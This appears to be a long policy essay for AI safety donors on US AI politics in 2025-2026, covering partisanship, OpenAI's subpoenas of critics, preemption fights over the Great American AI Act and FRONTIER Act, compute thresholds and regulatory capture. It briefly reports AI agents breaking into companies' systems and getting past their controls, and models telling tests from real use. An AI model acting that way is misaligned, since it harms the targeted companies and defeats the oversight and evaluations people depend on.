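A small circle of officials, specialists and interest groups handles most policy issues, usually through minor changes that few voters notice. A disaster, a social movement or a new moral argument can turn an issue into a partisan fight. This happened to gun control in the United States, where before the 1980s people mainly discussed it as a way to prevent crime.

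AI safety donors have good reason to fear a similar fight. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but an AI law still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a Republican president can veto it.

Advocates may have contributed to the problem in 2023, when many of them took their proposals to the Biden administration. One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that Biden's executive order on AI was enough by itself to turn Republicans against ideas that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agreed that advocates should not have pushed for an order that only one party supported. He also thought they had gained little from it, because it let a company release a model even after reporting that it seemed risky. But he thought Republican opposition was shallow and came from a dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 did not object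 to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the new administration's position.

The record since then is mixed. In July 2025, both parties voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, 29 House members wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, all of them Democrats, to demand explanations, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. President Trump complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

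Democrats and Republicans still sponsor AI bills together. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers build "kill switches" to shut their models down quickly. The FRONTIER Act also began with a sponsor from each party.

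It is harder to say whether ordinary Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on AI, because many of the polls that campaigners quote combine all voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A rating that low suggests that many Republicans dislike AI too, but it does not measure the gap between the two parties' voters or their views on particular rules.

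The clearest partisan shift came in the midterm campaign. Democrats in Texas and Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republicans, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Electricity bills, Trump's alliance with the industry and the industry's own donations can explain most of the shift without any influence from AI safety donors. The shift may also be temporary. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said her party's message about beating China had failed with voters, which gives Republicans a reason to become more critical of AI companies too.

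Some safety groups have nevertheless added to the division. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) announced a letter in which a coalition that included AI safety organisations urged several Democrats in Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement, partly because of the super PAC's links to the Trump administration. Citing those links is a sensible way to persuade Democrats, but it also gives Republicans reason to think that AI safety groups side with the Democrats. Nobody has shown that the letter lost the groups a Republican vote.

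Green-Lowe thought donors could avoid most of this damage cheaply. He advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties and to hire staff from both. He estimated that four hours of training would stop most people from comparing AI to climate change or COVID at work. Training can help advocates talk to Republicans, but it can't prevent a president from making AI a partisan issue.

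### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company over its change from a charity to a profit-making business. In August 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to send subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised it.

OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man brought the papers to his home in the evening. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and, separately, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy arriving as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring.

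At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI in the Musk lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Reporters who saw some of the subpoenas found demands for information about donors and for every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

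Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this routine fact-finding. Kwon said the company wanted to know who was funding its newly active critics and whether they were working with Musk. That was reasonable to ask in a lawsuit against Musk, who also owns a competing AI company, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI demanded Calvin's messages about a state bill. Encode and The Midas Project denied taking any money from Musk.

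The subpoenas did some harm. Johnston said insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading news reports about its subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Losing insurance could close a one-person organisation even if it never lost in court. Other groups said the legal work slowed them down.

There is no sign that OpenAI changed any law this way, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The publicity also hurt OpenAI, and some of its employees publicly questioned the tactic. Musk's lawsuit ended in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge agreed, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had been right to suspect its critics.

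A grantee cannot guarantee a donor's anonymity, because a party to a lawsuit may demand its records. Donors can reduce the harm such a demand does to a small group by helping it pay for lawyers and insurance before it needs them.

### Scrutiny from Washington

In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute that Coefficient Giving supports. He argued that it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose political work they do in the United States for a foreign organisation. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he called the institute's American branch a shell with a "virtual office" in his letter. The institute denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's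 *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*, and the Justice Department does not appear to have announced any action.

Cruz accused the institute's staff of lobbying, but much of his evidence was ordinary policy research. He listed a conference on safety frameworks, comments to federal agencies, a talk at a Senate forum and citations in draft NIST guidance. A donor who funded only research could have paid for the work behind all of these.

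Senator Cruz also investigated the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on AI policy but is not an AI safety group. FPF had supported a network of state legislators who wrote AI bills, but stopped because it feared "misperceptions" about its wider mission. It stopped before Cruz sent his letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, so his investigation did not cause the decision. But the decision shows that a nonprofit may abandon political work to protect its other work.

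In 2026 congressional Republicans began scrutinising foreign funding of campaigns against data centres. Their most serious step came in September, when two House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate a network of nonprofits tied to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai. The chairmen said the network had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups, according to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. They also asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money.

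In July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. In their letter, published by Rep. Lance Gooden's office (2026), they objected to Chinese and Russian state media attacking American export controls. AI safety donors were not the target, but investigators could extend some of the same questions to them because AI safety groups also lobby on export controls, mostly to tighten them. Moran, one of the six signatories, introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu within weeks, so at least one Republican could support a safety law while wanting an investigation of groups that oppose data centres.

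The tax authorities are a greater worry for foundations. The New York Times obtained an internal IRS memo, according to Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026). The memo showed at least four criminal investigations connected with Trump's campaign against left-wing networks he accuses of funding violence, and at least four referrals of tax-exempt groups for audits, but did not name the targets. The New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax status of George Soros's Open Society Foundations and other left-leaning organisations. Senators objected in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), pointing out that it is a crime for senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

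None of the organisations named in these accounts is a major AI safety funder, so a government attack on AI safety donors through the tax system is still only a fear. Such an attack could do far more damage than OpenAI's subpoenas, because a foundation that lost its tax status would have less money for laboratories and fellowships as well as for politics.

### Guilt by association

A donor who funds both campaigners and researchers gives opponents an easy way to attack the researchers. For this reason, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) warned funders to stay away from attempts to build a popular movement. Leicht pointed to research on environmental protest, which suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones if people see the two as clearly separate. Shared funding makes the separation hard to believe. A congressional fellow placed by the Horizon Institute,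 for instance, might have nothing to do with a protest outside an AI company, but a reporter could trace money for both to the same donor.

Leicht wrote that senior Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went, and readily dismissed advice they could link to the major funders. He named no officials, so this is hard to check. Press coverage offers firmer evidence. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes a "sweeping" campaign of influence in Washington by effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supplied many AI safety donors. It says the movement had gained influence at places including the research organisation RAND. One researcher who criticised the focus on existential risk asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding.

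Refusing to fund lobbying isn't enough to protect a donor from this suspicion, since it also falls on research organizations such as RAND. But if the donor also funds lobbying, critics can more easily portray the research as part of a campaign. Some donors may prefer to leave advocacy to people who fund no research. This helps only if the two groups of donors are independent, and it reduces the money available for advocacy.

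Fear of association has also made funders more secretive. When a critic asked which advocacy groups Open Philanthropy had turned down and why, a staff member replied that an "increasingly adversarial environment" limited how open it could be without undermining its partners' work. If Open Philanthropy published a grantee's weaknesses, for example, the grantee's opponents could quote them.

A large funder's silence about its grants has drawbacks too, because rejected applicants can't learn what they did wrong and smaller donors can't benefit from the funder's research. Silence also makes it easier to portray the grants as a hidden influence campaign. A government relations professional suggested that small donations from many people would make advocacy groups less vulnerable to attacks on a few rich backers.

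### Do weak groups use up officials' time?

Some funders worry that a poor advocacy group will take a meeting that a better one could have used. Green-Lowe's own estimates suggest the time is small. Four half-hour meetings a year with the Center for AI Policy would take up two of the 25 hours he thought a staffer had for AI, or 8%. For staffers who met the group only once a year, the figure would be 2%.

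Even these figures depend on the assumption that a meeting about AI displaces other work on AI, whereas Williams thought contact made officials more willing to spend time on the subject. Green-Lowe also said the advocacy groups were all missing meetings with important politicians because they had too few staff. He was asking donors for money when he wrote this, but if he was right, the shortage in 2025 was of advocates rather than of officials willing to see them.

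An advocate who insults a staffer or gets a basic fact wrong may make the office reluctant to see the next group. This loss of goodwill is harder to measure than lost time. Green-Lowe conceded this could happen, but thought ordinary politeness was enough to prevent it, since politicians deal with difficult people every day. He underestimated the importance of competence, because a polite advocate can still give bad advice on a bill. Even so, none of the people Williams consulted about the Center for AI Policy, including those who blamed it for its own failure, thought it had done more harm than good, so serious crowding out remains a fear rather than an established harm.

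### What can exaggeration cost?

An advocate who overstates a risk may win a meeting or a headline, then lose credibility when someone checks the claim. The Open Philanthropy staff member noted that people in Congress had already complained about weak evidence for some AI safety claims, though the staff member disagreed with most of their examples. The anonymous researcher in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* similarly complained that Washington had "skipped entirely" over research into whether the risk exists.

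Advocates who understand the subject can also overstate their case. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that researchers had shown mathematically that a wide variety of AI designs are likely to seek power. The best-known proof, from 2021, concerns idealised agents that always choose the best action for their goals. It does not show how a trained language model will behave, and an expert working for the industry could easily point this out to a committee.

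Popular campaigns have a stronger incentive to simplify. Leicht cited the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an early sign of this. He also pointed out that AI safety has no public measure of success comparable to road deaths, which seat belt campaigners could track each year. If nothing terrible happens for five years, supporters may conclude that the rules worked, while opponents say the danger was imaginary.

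The events of 2026 made some warnings easier to defend. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Jay Obernolte said the incident showed the urgency of the government centre that evaluates AI models. The break-in showed that agents can get past their controls and cause damage, but it did not prove that they will kill everyone, and an advocate who claimed it did would be open to the same complaint about weak evidence.

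People have complained that AI safety groups exaggerate, but no one has measured how much this has reduced the groups' influence on votes or legislation. A donor can still require grantees to separate what a test found from what they expect future systems to do.

### Was AI going to become political anyway?

Supporters of advocacy often reply that AI would have become a political issue without them, so keeping quiet would only have left the debate to others. Much of the evidence supports the first claim. Local opposition to data centres grew out of concerns such as electricity bills, the industry built its own super PACs, and AI agents attacked real companies. AI safety donors may have prompted a little of the super PAC spending, but they didn't cause the rest.

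Green-Lowe added that if experts who feared a catastrophe had said nothing for years, the public would later have accused them of keeping their fears to themselves. He also doubted that waiting could reduce the industry's opposition. Leicht had worried that losing in a state as friendly to regulation as California would persuade legislators elsewhere that the case for AI safety was weak. This did not happen after the veto of SB 1047, since California, New York and Illinois all passed AI safety laws within two years.

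Leicht objected to a mass movement for a different reason. He accepted that the public already supported regulation, but thought donors could ruin this advantage by organising that support. Legislators pay attention to a few thousand callers because they see the calls as a sign of what many other voters think. If legislators learn that a foundation paid to organise the callers, they may discount them and also the people who called for their own reasons.

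Opponents made accusations of this kind in 2026, mostly about Chinese money and data centres. OpenAI found that accounts probably based in China had posted claims that data centres raise electricity prices, but it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed. Voters still rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure that November. Widespread public anger seems hard to discredit this way, but a smaller campaign about losing control of AI, funded by a few rich donors, could be more vulnerable.

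Leicht also feared that more popular causes would take over a safety movement. The midterms partly supported this fear, since the successful candidates talked mainly about data centres and jobs. In a Transformer article on this problem, the organiser Alex McCoy said these were the things people were feeling now, and the article suggests that such worries may lead people to worry about extinction. Leicht preferred narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, as Encode does for young people. A donor could fund several of these without trying to create one large movement.

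Even if AI was bound to become a political issue, it didn't have to divide the parties as sharply as gun control does, and donors can still affect how divisive it becomes by choosing whom to fund. Caution like Good Ventures' former reluctance to fund some right-of-centre work may protect a donor's reputation, but it can also leave Republicans hearing about AI safety mainly from groups they distrust.

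## Does AI safety know enough about good policy to lobby now?

A donor can choose careful, well-connected grantees and still pay them to promote a bad law. AI safety researchers know enough to support some measures now, mainly those that give governments and the public more information about what AI companies are doing. They know much less about which models a government should keep off the market, or how officials would recognise them.

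### The case for waiting

The risks are hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that some models can distinguish tests from real use. A law that required companies to pass such tests might therefore allow a dangerous model to be released.

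The costs of regulation are no better known. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

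Mistakes in federal law also last. Green-Lowe preferred acts of Congress partly because Congress rarely repeals them, but that is a drawback if the act is bad. Colorado replaced its AI law within two years, but Congress seldom moves so fast. Even a decent first law can do harm if legislators then consider the subject settled. This is one of Bullock's main worries in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI. He thinks a federal law suited to the AI systems of 2026 could stay in place indefinitely, even as later systems need stricter rules.

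### Compute thresholds

Rules written early can also target the wrong thing. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, known as a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at 10²⁶. Legislators like compute thresholds because developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, and because a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

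A common rule of thumb multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens just reaches the threshold:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ calculations

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the threshold, based on 14.8 trillion training tokens and the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading American models of that year.

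Better methods make this problem worse over time. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations to train with about 4.4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and its range implies a 6-fold to 150-fold reduction over the same three years. Training thresholds also don't count the extra compute that many newer models use to answer questions.

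How much this matters depends on the danger. If the main worry is that the most advanced models will have abilities nobody has seen before, a compute threshold works fairly well, because the leading companies keep using more compute. It works badly against a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because cheaper models acquire the same ability a few years later. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, wanted governments to use them as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. An error in such a filter causes some extra paperwork or misses some reports, but the same error in a ban could be far more serious.

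The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026, shows how a law can build in the wrong kind of flexibility. Its threshold is also 10²⁶, which a Commerce Department official would review at least every two years and could raise. The clause gives the official no power to lower the threshold, although it requires the official to consider improvements in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it.

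### The case for acting now

Governments still make decisions about AI while safety advocates wait to lobby. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that the company got no due process. He expects more decisions like this without a new law. He also argues that a government needs years to hire experts and learn how to regulate, so it has to start before it knows exactly which rules it will need.

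In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demands for better evidence can become a way to avoid regulation, citing the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. They also point out that a very high standard of proof biases policy towards addressing risks that are easy to document. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so outsiders may never meet that standard unless a law makes the companies share it.

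Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), put more weight on evidence as a guide to which rules to adopt. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was a co-author. But the paper too supports laws that would produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose more about their safety work and by protecting outside researchers who test their products. The two papers differ mainly over what a government should do when evidence is missing, and much less over what it should do first.

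Even sceptics about superintelligence support some early action. Arvind Narayanan, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers' security. Stronger computer security is an example of resilience, since it helps against criminals as well as escaped AI agents. Resilience would be much less reassuring to someone who thinks an uncontrolled system could kill everyone before anybody recovered.

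The case for waiting is stronger for some laws than for others. Suppose a licensing law has a 60% chance of doing $100 billion of good and a 40% chance of doing $100 billion of harm. Its expected value is $20 billion. If a donor could wait until she knew whether the law was good, and support it only if it was, the expected value would be $60 billion, minus any benefit lost to the delay. Waiting is better if more than a third of the benefit survives the delay.

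Suppose a disclosure law has a 90% chance of doing $10 billion of good and a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. It is worth $8.9 billion now and at most $9 billion after waiting, so almost any delay is a loss. The calculation overstates the value of waiting, because two more years of research may not settle whether licensing would work. It also shows that the safer law can be worth less.

A donor who waits can lose the political opening as well as the years of protection. Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to back a federal bill. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped the House would pass the bill before the new Democratic majority arrived on January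 3.

### What do experts agree on?

Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023. They invited 92 people, and 51 replied. 98% of respondents agreed that the companies building the most advanced AI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses, and hire people to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The survey covered what companies should do, not what the law should require.

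In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Three stood out, with more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas:

- incident reports and the sharing of security information
- outside audits before release
- risk assessments before release.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for AI regulation, but the experts' fields ranged from biological weapons to discrimination.

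Neither survey used a random sample, and both took place before the incidents of 2026. They measured opinions about policies that few governments had tried. Still, they suggest that people who lobby for incident reporting or outside audits are promoting a view common among specialists, though the specialists may be wrong.

There is still little experience with AI safety laws. California's SB 53 had been in force for just over five months when Bullock wrote, and he had already found a weakness. Musk's company xAI met the requirement to publish a safety plan by releasing a brief, general document, and California had no realistic way to demand more. Disclosure laws may therefore need officials who can set a minimum standard for what companies disclose.

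The early laws also revealed a problem with the definition of an incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require harm, such as a death or an injury, before a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident. So a model that escaped without hurting anyone might not count, unless it had deceived its developer to do so. The federal draft of June 2026 dropped the harm requirement but left out deception. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act covered both deception and loss of control without harm. Legislators were learning from earlier texts, which is a reason to start with laws they can easily correct.

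### The Great American AI Act

The June draft was the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, a Californian who had supported the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft on June 4 to collect comments before introducing a bill. Most of the argument was about its offer of federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws, though it also covered education, jobs and research.

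The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out the safety side:

- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, including for models they used only internally.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as under California's SB 53.
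- Auditors licensed by the government would check whether large developers followed their plans and whether the plans were good enough.
- Workers punished for reporting a violation of federal AI law could get their jobs back with double back pay.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models, would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay experts more than normal government salaries.

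Fines could reach $1 million a day. In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws, as well as rules on how people use AI.

Bullock called this the best federal plan so far for governing the most advanced AI, because a federal agency could write detailed rules and license auditors far more effectively than Illinois could. But he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. It left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, and it did not protect workers who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

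He mainly objected to the preemption clause. He would have accepted a trade that replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk, but he expected courts to read the clause more broadly. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock thought courts would almost certainly strike down a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse images.

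ARI began its campaign before the draft came out. In May, it worked with Encode and other groups to start a Massachusetts petition, which gathered over 4,000 signatures. On the Monday before the release, it announced advertisements telling voters in Trahan's district to call her, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. Leicht describes one of them as ending with a candlelight vigil for dead children. ARI knew that preemption was coming because Trahan had said so, but it could hardly weigh the published safety rules against preemption in advertisements prepared before the release.

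ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that the draft would turn the protection states had already achieved into a ceiling, and that states had repeatedly acted on technology while Congress stalled. On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states also wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Two days later, more than 130 unions and civil society groups did the same. Industry groups also had complaints, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. ARI was therefore not solely responsible for the draft's difficulties.

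Leicht thinks ARI and its allies made two bets. They bet that they would be offered better terms as voters paid more attention to AI, and they bet on a coalition with child-safety groups, unions and populists who would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. He considers both bets reasonable, but thinks they discourage politicians from offering compromises.

He also complains more broadly that the AI safety movement has "no stable ask". In June, ARI did consistently demand federal safeguards that left state laws alone. Congress could learn from this what ARI would reject, but much less about what it wanted in a federal law. ARI's reaction to the FRONTIER Act in July was more specific (see the comparison below).

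| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date, according to ARI |
| State laws protecting children | At risk in some cases | Explicitly protected |
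| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for up to 90 days at a time |

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the changes and asked for others that were specific enough for a drafter to work with. He objected that preemption would start immediately, even though the new market in auditors would take years to develop, and that companies would still decide first whether to release a risky model. ARI also wanted a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

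Waiting has so far produced proposals with better terms. The July bill narrowed preemption, and Trahan's November revision would narrow it further. Lau and colleagues report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. But it still lacked Obernolte's support, and it cannot become law without Republicans. By waiting, the groups may have lost a chance to pass the earlier, flawed draft, though nobody knows whether it could have passed, and Leicht himself thought it probably would not have.

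Leicht sees disagreement within the movement as another reason to fund many separate groups rather than wait for agreement, because a united campaign could persuade Congress to pass a policy that then fails in practice. If a donor is unsure which policy is right, it is better to fund many groups than none, though some of her grantees will oppose one another's bills.

### How much must a donor know first?

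A law that forbids more usually requires more knowledge. The table starts with the least demanding proposals.

| Proposal | What a donor should know before she supports it | What happens if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans, whistleblower protection | Companies hold useful information that outsiders lack | Extra paperwork and vague documents |
| Incident reporting | Which events are worth reporting | Officials miss warnings or drown in trivial reports |
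| Outside audits | What a good audit checks, and who is able to do one | Weak audits make dangerous models look safe |
| Licensing before release | Which test results predict danger, and how much risk is acceptable | Officials block useful models or approve dangerous ones |
| An international halt | Stopping is safer than continuing, and governments can detect cheating | The world loses the benefits of AI, or a secret project gets ahead |

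The policies in the first two rows are the easiest to defend now. Supporting them requires little agreement about how dangerous AI is, and the reports they produce can help settle that question.

Audits are harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that federal proposals can depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires auditors to judge whether a company has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Nobody can currently quantify that comparison reliably.

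King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues that because the bill licenses auditors instead of writing technical standards into law, auditors can improve their methods as the science develops. Fathom, which has a stake in this kind of auditing, makes the same argument. Congress would not need to know how to test a model, but the Commerce Department would still have to tell good auditors from bad ones. ARI's objection about timing is strong here, because states would lose their powers before anyone knew whether the auditors were competent. Congress could address this by delaying preemption until licensed auditors were at work.

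Licensing requires officials to predict from tests how a model will behave once people use it, which the *International AI Safety Report* says is unreliable. A temporary emergency power requires less of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Officials would need evidence about that one model rather than a test that worked for every model.

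An international halt only partly belongs at the bottom of the table. Its supporters don't need to know which models are safe, since a halt would stop the most powerful ones regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares want one because they think nobody can tell safe models from dangerous ones in time. But supporters do need to be very confident that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and governments would need a way to verify that rivals had stopped. A donor who thinks extinction is likely could reasonably lobby for a halt despite doubts about the details. A donor who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 would need far better evidence to justify giving up the medical and economic benefits of further progress.

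### Can a law expire?

Legislators can make some mistakes temporary. A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A *review clause* requires officials to reconsider a rule on a schedule, but the rule stays in force. The Great American AI Act had both. Its preemption would have ended after three years, and from 2028 the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have recommended each year whether to update key definitions.

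The three-year limit in the June draft applied to preemption but not to the federal safety duties, so states would have regained their powers while companies' new obligations continued. The first audits were due within a year and later ones every six months, so Congress would have had about five rounds of results by the time it had to decide whether to renew preemption.

Three years is still a long time in this field. Bullock worried less about existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI systems would be more powerful. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said on a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Industry could also spend those years lobbying for an extension.

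Sunset clauses can end good laws too. A 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks was set to expire in 2025. Few people in Washington wanted to lose it, but it lapsed for about six weeks that autumn during a government shutdown. An AI incident-reporting law with a sunset clause could lapse the same way, and companies might hesitate to build reporting systems for rules that could soon expire.

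A donor can therefore ask her grantees to decide for each measure whether it should expire and how often it should be reviewed. Preemption, licensing and compute thresholds are good candidates for expiry or frequent review, because the knowledge behind them is weak and may change quickly. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting are safer to make permanent, with regular review of the definitions.

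## Does donor-funded advocacy serve the leading AI companies?

Companies sometimes shape laws for their own benefit, and critics of AI safety donors say this is already happening with AI. They argue that donor-funded advocacy frightens legislators into passing rules that only the richest AI companies can afford to follow. Some people who want much stricter rules complain instead that donors with money and friends in AI companies treat those companies too gently.

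### What counts as regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, against the public interest. In the classic account of the idea, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for established firms that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors by requiring a licence.

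Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 why such rules can attract sincere supporters. His example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. In the AI version of the story, safety campaigners are the Baptists and a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI is the bootlegger. The campaigners may be entirely sincere and still help these companies, so evidence of their sincerity doesn't rebut the charge.

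Capture is easy to allege and hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), wanted a stricter standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should:

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

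By this standard, a law that happens to benefit a company is not capture, and neither is one that a company lobbied for but that serves the public well. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a similar definition in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They point out that most people who discuss AI and capture think only of Stigler's version, in which big companies want strict rules. Companies can also capture policy by weakening or preventing rules.

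Both are likely in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the technology changes fast and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know little about AI have to ask those same companies for advice.

### The accusations of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute ran the main fellowship in the story. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in the federal government, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro 2023), a summary of Politico's findings. The three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on for help with AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal,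 whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI and who had just proposed licences for AI developers.

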